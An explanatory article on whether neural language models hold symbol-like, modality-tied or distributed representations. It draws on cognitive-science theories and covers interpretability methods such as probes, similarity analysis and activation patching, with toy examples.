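# Symbol-like, modality-tied and distributed representations in neural language models

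## What do symbol-like, modality-tied and distributed mean?

Representational format is the form in which a system holds information. The numeral 12 and a row of twelve pebbles represent the same number in different formats, and the format affects which operations are easy. A child can halve the row without knowing any arithmetic, while the numeral is far quicker to multiply. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about the format of human thought, and researchers now have much the same argument about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

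As a neural language model processes a text, it represents everything it has extracted from that text as long lists of numbers. These numbers might be symbol-like, meaning that they amount to discrete symbols that combine by rule. They might be modality-tied, meaning that they keep traces of the channel, such as print or sight, through which the information came in. Or they might be distributed, meaning that they form patterns in which no single number means much by itself. The three terms answer different questions, and more than one can apply to the same set of numbers.

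### How a transformer turns text into vectors

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes how probable each possible next piece is. The dominant design is the transformer. Its central innovation is attention, a mechanism that lets the model relate the pieces of a text to one another (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

Before a language model processes the words "The keys to the cabinet", software splits them into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training. The embedding depends only on the token, so "bank" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

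The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text to which every layer adds its output. One of a layer's two parts is a set of attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head compares a query vector computed there with key vectors computed at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position receives. The head then adds up a third set of vectors, the values, in proportion to these weights. In the example, a head could use this process to bring the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb.

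The other part of the layer, the feed-forward units, works at one position at a time. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, which in the simplest version turns every negative sum into zero. In proportion to the result, the unit adds a fixed vector of its own to the stream. If x stands for the residual stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes, apart from some rescaling,

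x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

and hands x″ to the next layer. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If all has gone well, "are" comes out more probable than "is".

The smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. Its residual stream holds 768 numbers at every position, and each layer has 3,072 feed-forward units. An activation vector is a list of the values in the residual stream or the feed-forward units at one layer and position for a particular input. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the 768 numbers at a late layer are the sum of the embedding and the contributions of all earlier layers. Information about spelling, grammar and subject matter can all be in the same numbers.

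### When a vector represents something

Almost any activation vector correlates with something in the input. Machine-learning practitioners often call any such vector a representation, but Millière and Buckner report that philosophical theories have converged on two stricter conditions. An internal state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information in later processing.

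Their example is grammatical number, meaning whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. To check whether a model represents number, a researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to read it from the model's activation vectors, then tests the probe on new sentences. If the probe succeeds, the information is available, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher removes only the number information from the vectors and checks which verbs the model produces. Millière and Buckner report that when Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, the erasure directly impaired the model's subject–verb agreement.

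A representation must also be capable of being wrong, which is harder to test. If a frog has a nerve cell that responds to flies and occasionally to bees, a theory based on causes alone implies that the cell stands for "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. The usual remedy is to appeal to function. On this view, a state represents what it is supposed to track, as determined by a history of selection. That history is evolution for an animal and mainly training for a network. This provides a standard of correctness, so researchers can look for errors. When a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, a researcher can check whether the probe reads "plural" from the internal state, push the state towards "singular", and see whether the verb changes. If it does, the mistake probably lay in what the model represented and not in some later step.

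A representation is an internal state that later processing uses because it carries information about something. This definition doesn't specify a format, so a row of pebbles, a written word and a pattern over 768 numbers could all satisfy it.

### Three accounts from cognitive science

The symbolic account goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in 1975 that people think in a language of thought, an inner system of symbols that combine much as words do in a sentence. Its most thorough recent defence is *The Best Game in Town*, a 2022 survey by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum. The survey describes six properties that make a format language-like.

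- Discrete constituents are separable parts. One can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave everything else standing, whereas in a picture of a pink square the region that shows the colour is the region that shows the shape.
- Role-filler independence means that an element keeps its identity whatever position it occupies, and the position keeps its identity whatever occupies it. "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and in "Mary loves John".
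- Predicate-argument structure joins a predicate to the thing it applies to, and the result can be true or false. The structure has to exist in the vehicle itself. A single unit that switches on whenever John smokes would express the right proposition without having any such structure.
- Logical operators are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if", which work the same way whatever they apply to.
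- Inferential promiscuity is availability for inference, automatically and without the help of a spoken language.
- Abstract content leaves out sensory detail, as a symbol for "bottle" would if it encoded no particular shape or colour.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat the six properties as partly independent scales on which a format can be more or less like a language, so a format need not have all six. They predict that the properties will tend to occur together, which makes the hypothesis testable, though harder to refute by showing that any single property is missing. The survey drew thirty commentaries, some of them critical. *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* accepts that some behaviour is compatible with a language of thought but argues that the idea is a poor way to understand human cognition.

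A narrower notion is more useful for neural networks. A code is symbol-like if its elements are discrete, they can move between positions without changing identity, and the rules that combine them don't depend on what the elements represent. To illustrate the last condition, Millière and Buckner borrow an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who distinguishes processes that depend on particular contents from processes that don't. A model that has learned to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has a disposition that works only for those words, whereas the logical rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" applies to any P and Q.

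The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed the view that most directly opposed amodal symbols. *Perceptual symbol systems* (Barsalou, 1999) describes the amodal view as the claim that the mind translates what it perceives into a separate inner language, whose symbols bear no resemblance to the perceptions that produced them. The inner symbol for a chair would be as unlike the sight of a chair as the word "chair" is. Barsalou concluded that similarities between amodal symbols need not follow similarities between the things perceived. For example, the symbols for blue and green need not be more alike than the symbols for blue and red.

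Barsalou proposed instead that concepts reuse the brain's perceptual systems. When someone attends to one aspect of an object they see, such as its shape, the brain stores a record of the neural activity that underlay that aspect. Records of the same kind together form what Barsalou called a simulator, which can partly re-create the original activity when the object is absent. Thinking of a colour therefore partly reactivates the systems used to see colour. The neural records can function unconsciously, so they are not the same as conscious mental images. The philosopher Jesse Prinz defended a related position in 2002, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues class both men as concept empiricists, who hold that concepts have a sensory basis.

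Barsalou argued against amodal symbols partly on the evidence that damage to the visual system disrupts thinking about categories that people know mainly by sight, such as birds. He also objected that nobody had explained how the brain translates perceptions into amodal symbols, or how it links those symbols back to the things they stand for. The second objection has some force against a theory of brains, but less against a claim about a language model, where every step from input to internal state can be inspected.

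The distributed account starts from neural networks. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast this with the most obvious scheme, local representation, which uses one unit for each thing the network has to represent. They grant that a local representation is easy to understand and build. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, had already built a distributed model of memory. Its many simple units excite and inhibit one another through adjustable connections, and it processes information by forming patterns of activation over them.

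Ten on/off units can represent ten things with a local code, but they have 1,024 possible patterns of activity. Patterns can also overlap. If the patterns for "dog" and "wolf" share most of their active units, a change in the connections that improves the network's response to dogs will also affect its response to wolves, which may improve or worsen.

### One code can be all three

The main question for Fodor is whether elements are discrete and combinable, for Barsalou whether the code depends on the input channel, and for Hinton and colleagues how many units a code is spread over. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two, as a small invented code shows.

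Suppose a network has to record which animal chases which. It has eight on/off units, the first four for the chaser and the last four for the animal it chases. Every animal has a pattern with two units on and two off:

| Animal | Pattern |
|---|---|
| cat | 1100 |
| dog | 1010 |
| goat | 1001 |
| horse | 0110 |
| cow | 0101 |
| pig | 0011 |

"The dog chases the cat" is then 1010 1100, and "the cat chases the dog" is 1100 1010. The code is distributed because no single unit identifies an animal. The leftmost unit in each block, for example, is on for the cat, the dog and the goat. Suppose the designer assigns the patterns at random, and the network produces 1010 for a dog whether the input is the printed word, the spoken word or a photograph. The code is then also amodal. It is symbol-like too, provided the network corrects small disturbances back to one of the six permitted patterns. "Dog"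 has the same pattern in either block, and a rule that swaps the two blocks reverses who chases whom, whichever animals are involved.

A code can lose any one of the three properties and keep the other two. If photographs of dogs produced one pattern and the word "dog" another, the code would be modality-tied but still discrete and distributed. If each block had six units and each unit stood for one animal, the code would be local. If the pattern for "dog" changed with what the dog was chasing, the code would no longer be symbol-like, however many units it used.

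The theorists allow for such mixtures. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues note that a language of thought could in principle be specific to one sense, with different symbols or grammar for vision and hearing, though they expect abstract content to go with the other properties. Barsalou held that his perceptual symbols combine productively, as words do, but described them as "dynamic, not discrete". Each is a pattern over associated neurons, and its activity varies with context and with what the brain has stored since. Although the internal patterns of many neural networks are distributed, he counted them as amodal because training starts from small random weights, and different starting weights would lead to different patterns for the same inputs.

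That last argument supports a weaker conclusion than Barsalou drew from it. Random starting weights make it arbitrary which units carry which pattern, but not which patterns resemble each other. Two networks could use different units for colours and both place blue nearer to green than to red, and Barsalou himself used that kind of resemblance to identify a code that keeps a link with perception.

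This separation also helps clarify what older disputes are about. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to explain the systematic character of thought or merely implement a symbol system. Their argument concerns discreteness and combination, and does not depend on whether the symbols are modal.

### Where the line between modal and amodal runs

Philosophers have had more trouble with the distinction between modal and amodal representations than with the other two. In *The Modal—Amodal Distinction in the Debate on Conceptual Format*, Haimovici (2018) finds difficulties with each of three criteria that researchers have used to draw it: the type of input a representation responds to, its relation to perceptual states, and its location in the brain. All three criteria were designed for brains, and each means something slightly different when applied to a neural network.

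If we define representations by their input, a modal representation responds to one kind of stimulus, such as sound, and an amodal one responds in the same way to several. This makes amodal representations hard to distinguish from multimodal ones, which draw on several senses and so also respond to several kinds of stimulus. According to an informal survey that Haimovici mentions, researchers who wrote "amodal" had meant "multimodal". This definition would also count nearly every concept as amodal, because nearly every concept has a name, and hearing the name is another way to activate the concept.

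To test whether a network's representation is tied to a modality, researchers can present the same content as a caption, a photograph and a recording, and measure how closely the activation vectors agree. A vector that responds to both pictures and words may be multimodal, with separate parts for each, or amodal, with a single part common to both. If a probe trained to detect dogs from captions also detects them from photographs, at least some of the code is common. Agreement can also be a matter of degree, which suits networks better than a choice between two labels. The fact that pictures and words end up as vectors of the same length in the same residual stream is not evidence of a common code, because the architecture guarantees this whatever the vectors contain.

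The criterion of relation to perceptual states concerns structural resemblance and has two versions. In one, a modal representation resembles the thing it represents. Haimovici rejects this version, citing the philosopher Edouard Machery's counterexample of the analog computer, whose internal quantities mirror what they represent although the machine perceives nothing. In the other version, which is Barsalou's own, a modal representation resembles the perceptual state that produced it. For a model that takes in images, researchers can test this by comparing the similarities among its later activation vectors with the similarities among the vectors in its image-processing part. A model that has only ever received text has no perceptual states to compare, so researchers can only compare its vectors with human judgements or with the activations of a separate vision model, which measures resemblance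 to perception outside the text model.

By the criterion of location, a representation is modal if it belongs to the brain systems for perception and action. Haimovici considers this the clearest of the three criteria but still hard to apply, because it is uncertain where the perceptual systems end and whether an active region holds the concept or merely helps. In semantic dementia, for example, damage to the anterior temporal lobe (the front part of the brain's side lobe) impairs concepts across all the senses. Defenders of amodal concepts think the concepts are stored in this region, while their opponents think it only coordinates knowledge that remains in the sensory areas. When sensory areas are active during a conceptual task, the opponents take the concepts to be stored there, and the defenders reply that these areas only help. Machery suggests that the brain is merely using them for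 part of the task.

In a network, location means the part that does the processing, which could be an image encoder (if the model has one), the layers closest to the input, or the middle layers. Researchers can switch off any of these parts and see which tasks the model does worse on, far more precisely than brain injuries allow. As with brain injuries, though, the results are ambiguous. If switching off a part leaves the model unable to answer questions about dogs, the model needed that part to answer them, but the part may have retrieved the information rather than stored it.

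The criteria can also conflict in a single case. Humans and many animals have an approximate sense of number, which lets them distinguish 8 from 16 more easily than 15 from 16. It works about equally well for things seen and things heard, so it is amodal by the criterion of input. But the leading models of this sense encode quantity as a magnitude that grows with the number of items, either as charge building up in an accumulator or as total activity across a group of neurons. That makes it modal by the criterion of resemblance. The criterion of location also suggests, less firmly, that it is modal, because monkeys have neurons that respond most strongly to particular quantities, much as cells in the visual system respond most strongly to edges or faces. Anyone who calls a representation modal or amodal, in a brain or a network, therefore has to name the criterion.

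Behaviour alone will not decide such cases. Haimovici recalls a proof by the psychologist John Anderson that, for any representation and the process that operates on it, a different representation can produce identical behaviour if the process is changed to compensate. In a network, unlike in most brains, researchers can study both the representation and the process.

For a model that learns from text alone, "modality-tied" can mean two things. The first is that the model's states are tied to text itself, so that they depend on the form of the words, meaning their spelling, script or language. A model would be modality-tied in this sense if its internal state for "dog" differed greatly from its state for "DOG" or for the French "chien". The second is that the model's states carry traces of sensory experience, which could have reached it only through what people wrote about the things they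 saw, heard and touched. Barsalou's strict definition would rule this out, since a text-only model has no sensory systems to reuse. Experiments can still test whether its states preserve some of the structure of human perception, which is a separate question from whether those states refer to anything in the world.

The same vector can be modality-tied on one reading but not on the other. If a model's vector for "blue" were identical in English, French and Japanese, it would not depend on the form of the text. But if it were also closer to the vector for "green" than to the one for "red", matching how similar the colours look, it would still reflect some visual structure.

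## What does each account predict?

Each of the three accounts has a strong version that rules out a lot and a weak version that is more plausible but rules out less. The concept of a lemon shows how they differ.

The strong symbol-like account predicts that a language model has one discrete code for lemon, identical in every sentence, and that the rules operating on it ignore what it stands for. The weak version predicts that the model only approximates this. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) calls a network's behaviour near-discrete when a small part of the network has an interpretable causal role in handling a single piece of linguistic information, though other parts may contribute too.

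The strong modality-tied account holds that each channel has its own code and that the codes have little in common. If so, models that learn from text, from captioned images and from physical interaction should organise their concepts in incompatible ways, as Milano and Nolfi (2026) explain in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*. The weak version holds that a code keeps traces of the channel it came through, but that other channels can activate it. Barsalou's theory is weak in this sense, because it allows the word "lemon" to reactivate a visual record of lemons.

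On the strong distributed account, every unit that is active for a lemon is also active for many other things, and the pattern shifts with context. The weak version requires only a pattern over many units. That pattern may be stable, and some of its units may respond mostly to lemons. Hinton and colleagues defended something close to the weak version. They described distributed representations as one way of implementing semantic networks (webs of linked concepts) and production systems (sets of if-then rules), and thought it wrong to treat them as rivals to such schemes.

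For a lemon, the six versions lead to these expectations:

| Observation | Symbol-like | Modality-tied | Distributed | Does it separate the accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity: does any single unit respond only to lemons? | Strong: no prediction. Weak: some small part of the network does, perhaps one unit. | Strong: if so, only to the word or only to photographs. Weak: it prefers one of them. | Strong: no. Weak: a few may, among many shared units. | Separates local from distributed codes |
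| Deletion: what does the model lose along with one unit? | Strong: no prediction. Weak: mainly lemons, if the unit belongs to the lemon part. | Strong: lemons in one channel only. Weak: lemons mostly in one channel. | Strong: a little accuracy on many concepts. Weak: slightly more on lemons than on the rest. | Separates local from distributed codes |
| Similarity: is lemon closer to lime than to hammer? | Strong: it need not be. Weak: yes, if the codes share parts such as "citrus". | Strong: only as far as the two are alike in that channel. Weak: partly for that reason. | Strong: yes, with no sharp boundary between lemon and lime. Weak: yes, perhaps with a boundary. | Fits all |
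| Word and picture: do both produce the same code? | Strong: yes. Weak: the same core, with some detail from the channel. | Strong: no. Weak: the codes overlap, but the channel remains detectable. | Strong and weak: no prediction. | Separates strongly modality-tied from amodal codes |
| Role swap: does lemon keep its code when "The lemon hides the coin" becomes "The coin hides the lemon"? | Strong: yes, exactly. Weak: nearly. | Strong: no, if the code works like a picture. Weak: no prediction. | Strong: no. Weak: yes, if both roles use the same pattern. | Separates symbol-like from context-bound codes |
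| New filler: can lemon be a subject if the model has met it only as an object? | Strong: yes, as easily as any familiar subject. Weak: yes, less reliably. | Strong: only in the channel where the model learned the role. Weak: best in that channel. | Strong: as far as lemon resembles earlier subjects. Weak: yes, if training favoured reusable patterns. | Separates symbol-like from similarity-based codes, through the pattern of errors |
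| Sensory ratings: can a researcher recover how sour or yellow people find lemons from a text-only model? | Strong: yes, through links to symbols such as "sour". Weak: yes. | Strong: no. Weak: yes, for properties people write about. | Strong: yes, from the whole pattern. Weak: yes, perhaps from a few units. | Fits all except the strong modality-tied version |
| Interference: does the model confuse items when many are active? | Strong: only once memory is full. Weak: somewhat more with each item. | Strong: only within a channel. Weak: mostly within a channel. | Strong: yes, especially lemon with lime. Weak: little, if the patterns barely overlap. | Separates the strong versions only |

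No row sets all three accounts against one another, because they answer different questions.

### Single units

A symbol-like code can be local or distributed. Finding a single unit that represents lemons would therefore be evidence against a strongly distributed code, but it would not show that the model uses symbols.

Researchers can distinguish local from distributed codes better by deleting units than by recording from them. In some networks with local codes, activity spreads from the unit for one concept to the units for related concepts, so the concept of a lemon activates many units, as it does in a distributed network. Hinton and colleagues conceded that this makes the two kinds of network hard to tell apart. The main difference they saw is that the local network has one unit that acts as a "handle" for the concept, making it easy to attach conventional facts such as its name. Deleting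 the handle for lemon should leave the network unable to name lemons but still able to name limes. No single unit in a strongly distributed network has that role.

A large and specific loss after deleting a unit is better evidence than no loss. A network with a local code might have two units for lemon, so deleting only one would change nothing, which is also what the distributed account predicts.

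### Similarity, pictures and sensory ratings

All three accounts could explain a finding that a model's code for lemon is closer to its code for lime than to its code for hammer. The distributed account explains it directly, since similar things share units. A symbol system might build its code for lemon from the codes for "yellow", "sour" and "citrus", and its code for lime would then share "sour" and "citrus".

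The accounts predict different neighbors for "lemon". A representation tied to spelling should put it near "demon" and "melon", one tied to sight near "tennis ball", and one tied to taste near "vinegar". If "grapefruit" is much closer than any of these, the representation is probably more abstract, although grapefruit also shares many of lemon's sensory properties.

A common code for the word "lemon" and a photograph of a lemon would refute the view that every channel has a separate code. It would not refute Barsalou's view, since he would expect the word to call up some of what the photograph does. To distinguish his view from an amodal one, a researcher would need to check whether the common code still reflects visual similarity. If it does, the representation of a lemon should be close to that of a tennis ball even when the input is a word.

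Sensory ratings from a text-only model are even less decisive. People write that lemons make them wince and that a wall is lemon yellow, so a model could learn a good deal about sourness and colour from which words occur together. Milano and Nolfi favour an explanation of this kind for what language models know about the physical world. A harder test would use properties that people notice but seldom mention, such as how a lemon's weight feels in the hand. If the model gets sensory information only through what people write, it should do worse on these.

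### Roles, new fillers and interference

The role swap tests both whether lemon has a discrete code and whether that code stays the same across roles. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point out that "green apple" and "green pen" could each consist of separate parts even if the part for green changed with its neighbour. Similarly, a model could have one discrete code for lemon as subject and another for lemon as object. Picture-like formats tend to fail the test for a different reason. Moving a tree's marker on a map changes where the map represents the tree as being, so the marker's content changes with its position.

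A distributed code can pass the test if it has separate groups of units for separate roles, like the invented code for animals chasing one another. Hinton and colleagues proposed such a scheme, in which the roles are local and the items that fill them are distributed. But lemon need not have the same pattern in both groups. If the patterns differ, what the network learns about lemons as agents may not carry over to lemons that are acted on.

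The prediction about new fillers goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who thought that anyone able to understand "dogs chase cats" must be able to understand "cats chase dogs". Suppose a model has met lemons only as things that people cut, squeeze and buy. If it applies a general rule for subjects, it should cope with "The lemon hides the coin" straight away. (A large language model has almost certainly read sentences with lemons as subjects, so an experimenter would have to train a small model on text without them.)

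Success with lemon alone would not show that the model has such a rule. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) lists automatic generalisation as an advantage of distributed patterns. Because similar things share units, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also predict that gorillas like them. Hinton and colleagues add that this prediction weakens if the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions.

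On the distributed account, a network trained on sentences with limes and oranges as subjects should do well with "lemon" as a subject, and one trained only on sentences about people and dogs should do worse. Experiments therefore need to vary how closely the new subject resembles those in the training data. A drop in accuracy as resemblance decreases would support the distributed account, while constant accuracy would support the symbol-like account.

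Interference is similarly linked to resemblance. Suppose a model has one unit each for lemon, lime, green and yellow, and reads about a lemon on a green plate and a lime on a yellow one. All four units are active, but they would also be active if the plates were swapped. This ambiguity is called the binding problem. A unit for every combination would solve it, but ten fruits and ten colours would then take 100 units instead of 20.

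Broadly tuned units, each covering many neighbouring possibilities, are more economical. If items vary along k dimensions and each of n units responds to anything within a distance r of its centre, Hinton and colleagues calculate that the accuracy a of the code follows

a ∝ n r^(k−1)

With six dimensions, doubling r makes the code 32 times as accurate, but this gain holds only when few items are present. Once lemon, lime and grapefruit all fall within range of the same units, the pattern of activity no longer shows which combination is present. As a rule of thumb, the width of a unit's range should be about the distance between items that are present together. Errors should therefore increase as a scene becomes more crowded, especially for similar items.

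A distributed network can avoid interference altogether by using orthogonal patterns, which don't overlap in their effects, but it then loses automatic generalisation. For example, if a network never confuses lemons with limes because their patterns are orthogonal, what it learns about lemons should not automatically carry over to limes.

### Why one result rarely refutes an account

A distributed code can behave very much like symbols. Boleda illustrates this with the sigmoid, a function that many neural networks have used to turn a unit's input into an output between 0 and 1. Raising the input from −0.5 to 0.5 moves the output from about 0.38 to 0.62, a graded change. Raising the input from 6 to 7 moves it only from 0.998 to 0.999, so the unit behaves like a switch that is already on. Training can push the same unit into either range, and a network can be graded for some inputs and nearly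 discrete for others.

Researchers disagree about how closely a network must imitate symbolic combination. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that networks that bind fillers to roles by multiplying vectors only simulate it, because the original elements don't keep their identity in the result. Someone who cares only whether the network can later recover a filler, such as lemon, may find it too strict to require that the elements keep their identity.

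Behavioural evidence is even more open to interpretation. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, draw on David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. Grammar may be the right description of the problem a language model has to solve. If so, a model that solves it well will look rule-governed whatever procedure it uses. Griffiths and colleagues think networks might simply implement symbol systems, or might work so differently that theories should drop symbols altogether, but they expect the truth to lie in between.

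Failures are ambiguous too. *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* argues that discrete constituents and role-filler independence describe even human cognition poorly. If so, a model that makes errors when the subject is unusual may lack classical symbols and still be like people in that respect.

Barsalou complained that theories of amodal symbols can explain any finding after the fact, and argued that a theory deserves more credit for findings it predicted. If a model correctly describes lemons as sour, the theorist can add a link from the symbol for lemon to the symbol for sour. The weak versions of the other accounts have the same problem. A defender of distributed codes can credit reusable patterns when accuracy does not drop on new fillers, and a defender of modality-tied codes can call a code shared by words and pictures multimodal.

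Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect language-like properties to occur together, which matters because combinations of results are harder to explain away. Suppose that the model's code for lemon stayed the same when lemon swapped roles, that new subjects worked equally well whether or not they resembled old ones, and that the model rarely confused lemons with limes. A weak distributed account could accommodate all three results only by describing a code that is also symbol-like. The strong distributed account predicts the opposite of each result.

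## How can the form of a representation be tested?

Researchers can test predictions about how a model represents lemons by reading information out of its activation vectors, comparing the vectors with one another, or changing them and observing the output. Reading alone can mislead, as a made-up model with very short vectors illustrates.

### Information that is stored but not used

Suppose a model stores grammatical number in both components of a two-dimensional activation vector. Both are 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. Later layers read only the first component and produce "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative.

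A researcher trains a probe on the second number alone. The probe distinguishes plural subjects from singular ones in new sentences with 100% accuracy. The researcher then runs the model on "The key to the cabinets" and copies in numbers from a run on "The keys to the cabinets".

| Copied from the plural sentence | Resulting vector | Probe on the second number | Model's verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, −1) | singular | is |
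| Second number | (−1, 1) | plural | is |
| First number | (1, −1) | singular | are |
| Both numbers | (1, 1) | plural | are |

Changing the second number flips the probe's output but doesn't change the verb. The second number carries information about the subject, but it does not represent the subject in the strict sense, because no later processing uses it. Someone who relied on probes would also get the form of the representation wrong, concluding that the code for grammatical number is spread over two units when the model uses a local code in one.

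### Linear probes

A linear probe turns an activation vector h into a probability for each possible label y:

y ~ softmax(Ah + b)

A holds the learned weights, b holds the learned offsets, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. With two labels, this amounts to taking a weighted sum of the numbers in h and applying a cut-off. Using the probe therefore assumes that the property varies along a direction in activation space. Many distributed codes satisfy this assumption, and so does a local code, since a single unit is also a direction.

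Probes are most useful for the question about channels, as in the test with captions and photographs. Training them on smaller and smaller sets of units also gives a rough idea of how spread out a representation is. They reveal little about whether it is discrete, because a probe with the labels "singular" and "plural" returns one or the other even if the underlying vectors vary smoothly between them.

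High accuracy can also come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag in every context. Knowledge of English is no help with such tags, so a probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined

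selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random ones, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with one nonlinear hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The more flexible probe was barely more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising the random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

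Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's accuracy may be higher because a probe can identify the word more easily there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this kind of control because it makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either, so the control rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that prompts the language model itself. The probe reached 74.48% on random tags, but other tests suggested that it was selective, so success with random labels may not come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can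 encode the labels given the vectors, which reduces the need to tune the probe's size.

The right control for a probe depends on which shortcut the probe could use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Performance is measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful patch above a random failed one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

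A low score can mislead too, because a linear probe can fail even when the information is present. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two rare yes-or-no features that share one dimension, with h = f₁ − f₂. If f₁ is "lemon" and f₂ is "hammer", h is 1 for a lemon, −1 for a hammer, and 0 for neither or both. A decoder that keeps only the positive part of h recovers "lemon" perfectly unless a hammer is also present, but the best linear estimate explains only half the variance in "lemon", however rare the features are.

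### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by which items each treats as alike. For every pair of items i and j, the researcher calculates the similarity of their activation vectors, for instance as an inner product:

Mᵢⱼ = yᵢ · yⱼ

The researcher then correlates the entries of M for one system with those for the other. Suppose that in one network lemon and lime have a similarity of 0.8, and hammer has a similarity of 0.1 to each. If the corresponding values in another network are 0.7 and 0.2, the correlation is 1, even if the networks have different numbers of units. The second set of similarities can also come from human ratings or a hypothesis.

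This makes the method well suited to testing whether a code preserves the structure of perception, which is one meaning of "modality-tied". It cannot measure how widely the code is spread across units, because rotating the activation space can turn a local code into a distributed one without changing any inner product. For example, if one unit stands for "sour" and another for "yellow", a 45-degree rotation makes both units respond to both properties. The method can also miss discreteness, because a single correlation would not reveal whether the similarities fall into tight clusters.

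A high score doesn't show that two channels share a code. A model could represent words and photographs in separate units and still place lemon near lime in both, in which case a probe trained on one would fail on the other. The score could also reflect something incidental, such as how common each item is.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that a low score is just as ambiguous. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. Let A be the matrix that maps features to units, and let G = AᵀA record how much each pair of feature directions overlaps. For two networks a and b that encode the same uncorrelated features, the score is approximately

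ρ ≈ tr(GₐG_b) / √(tr(Gₐ²) tr(G_b²))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score thus depends on how each network packs its features. If the networks choose their directions independently at random, with n features and far fewer units m, then ρ ≈ m/n. Two networks that each store the same 1,000 features in 100 units would score about 0.1. In simulations, Liu and colleagues even found that pairs with only some features in common could outscore more compressed pairs with identical features. Real networks may choose more similar directions than random ones, so the size of the error in practice is uncertain. Linear centred kernel alignment, another popular measure, follows the same formula.

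### Activation patching and causal mediation

Activation patching was the operation in the table. If x is the original input, x′ the one that supplies the patch, and s a score such as the model's preference for "are" over "is", the effect of patching h is

effect = s(x; h ← h(x′)) − s(x)

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of the total effect of changing the input passes through h. If switching from x to x′ raises s by 10 and patching h alone raises it by 8, h's share is 80%. The shares of different parts needn't add up to 100%, because parts can duplicate or counteract one another.

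Patching can help answer all three questions, depending on what researchers copy. To measure spread, they can look for the smallest set of units that transfers the behaviour. To compare channels, they can copy an activation produced by a photograph into a run on text. Discreteness is harder to test, but patching can show whether an element still works when moved to another role. Researchers also look for abstract rules this way.

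Patching and probing can give conflicting results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the positions showing the objects, but patching those positions had no effect. In middle layers, patching them changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

Patching, like deletion, can miss a representation that has backup copies. Suppose later layers in the toy model use the larger of the two numbers. Copying a singular value into either position of (1, 1) would not change the verb, even though the model uses both positions, but copying a plural value into either position of (−1, −1) would. Researchers therefore need to patch in both directions and to patch several parts at once.

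Patching a direction instead of whole units can also mislead, because the patch may change a value that is the same in both sentences. Suppose the toy model has a third number that is 0 in every sentence, and later layers read the first number plus twice the third. The singular vector is now (−1, −1, 0) and the plural one is (1, 1, 0). A researcher looking for the direction that carries grammatical number tries one that points equally along the second and third numbers. The two sentences differ along this direction only because their second numbers differ. To match the plural value, the patch raises both numbers in the singular vector by 1, which gives (−1, 0, 1). Later layers then read −1 + 2 = 1, and the verb becomes "are". But copying the second and third numbers in full from the plural vector gives (−1, 1, 0), and the verb stays "is".

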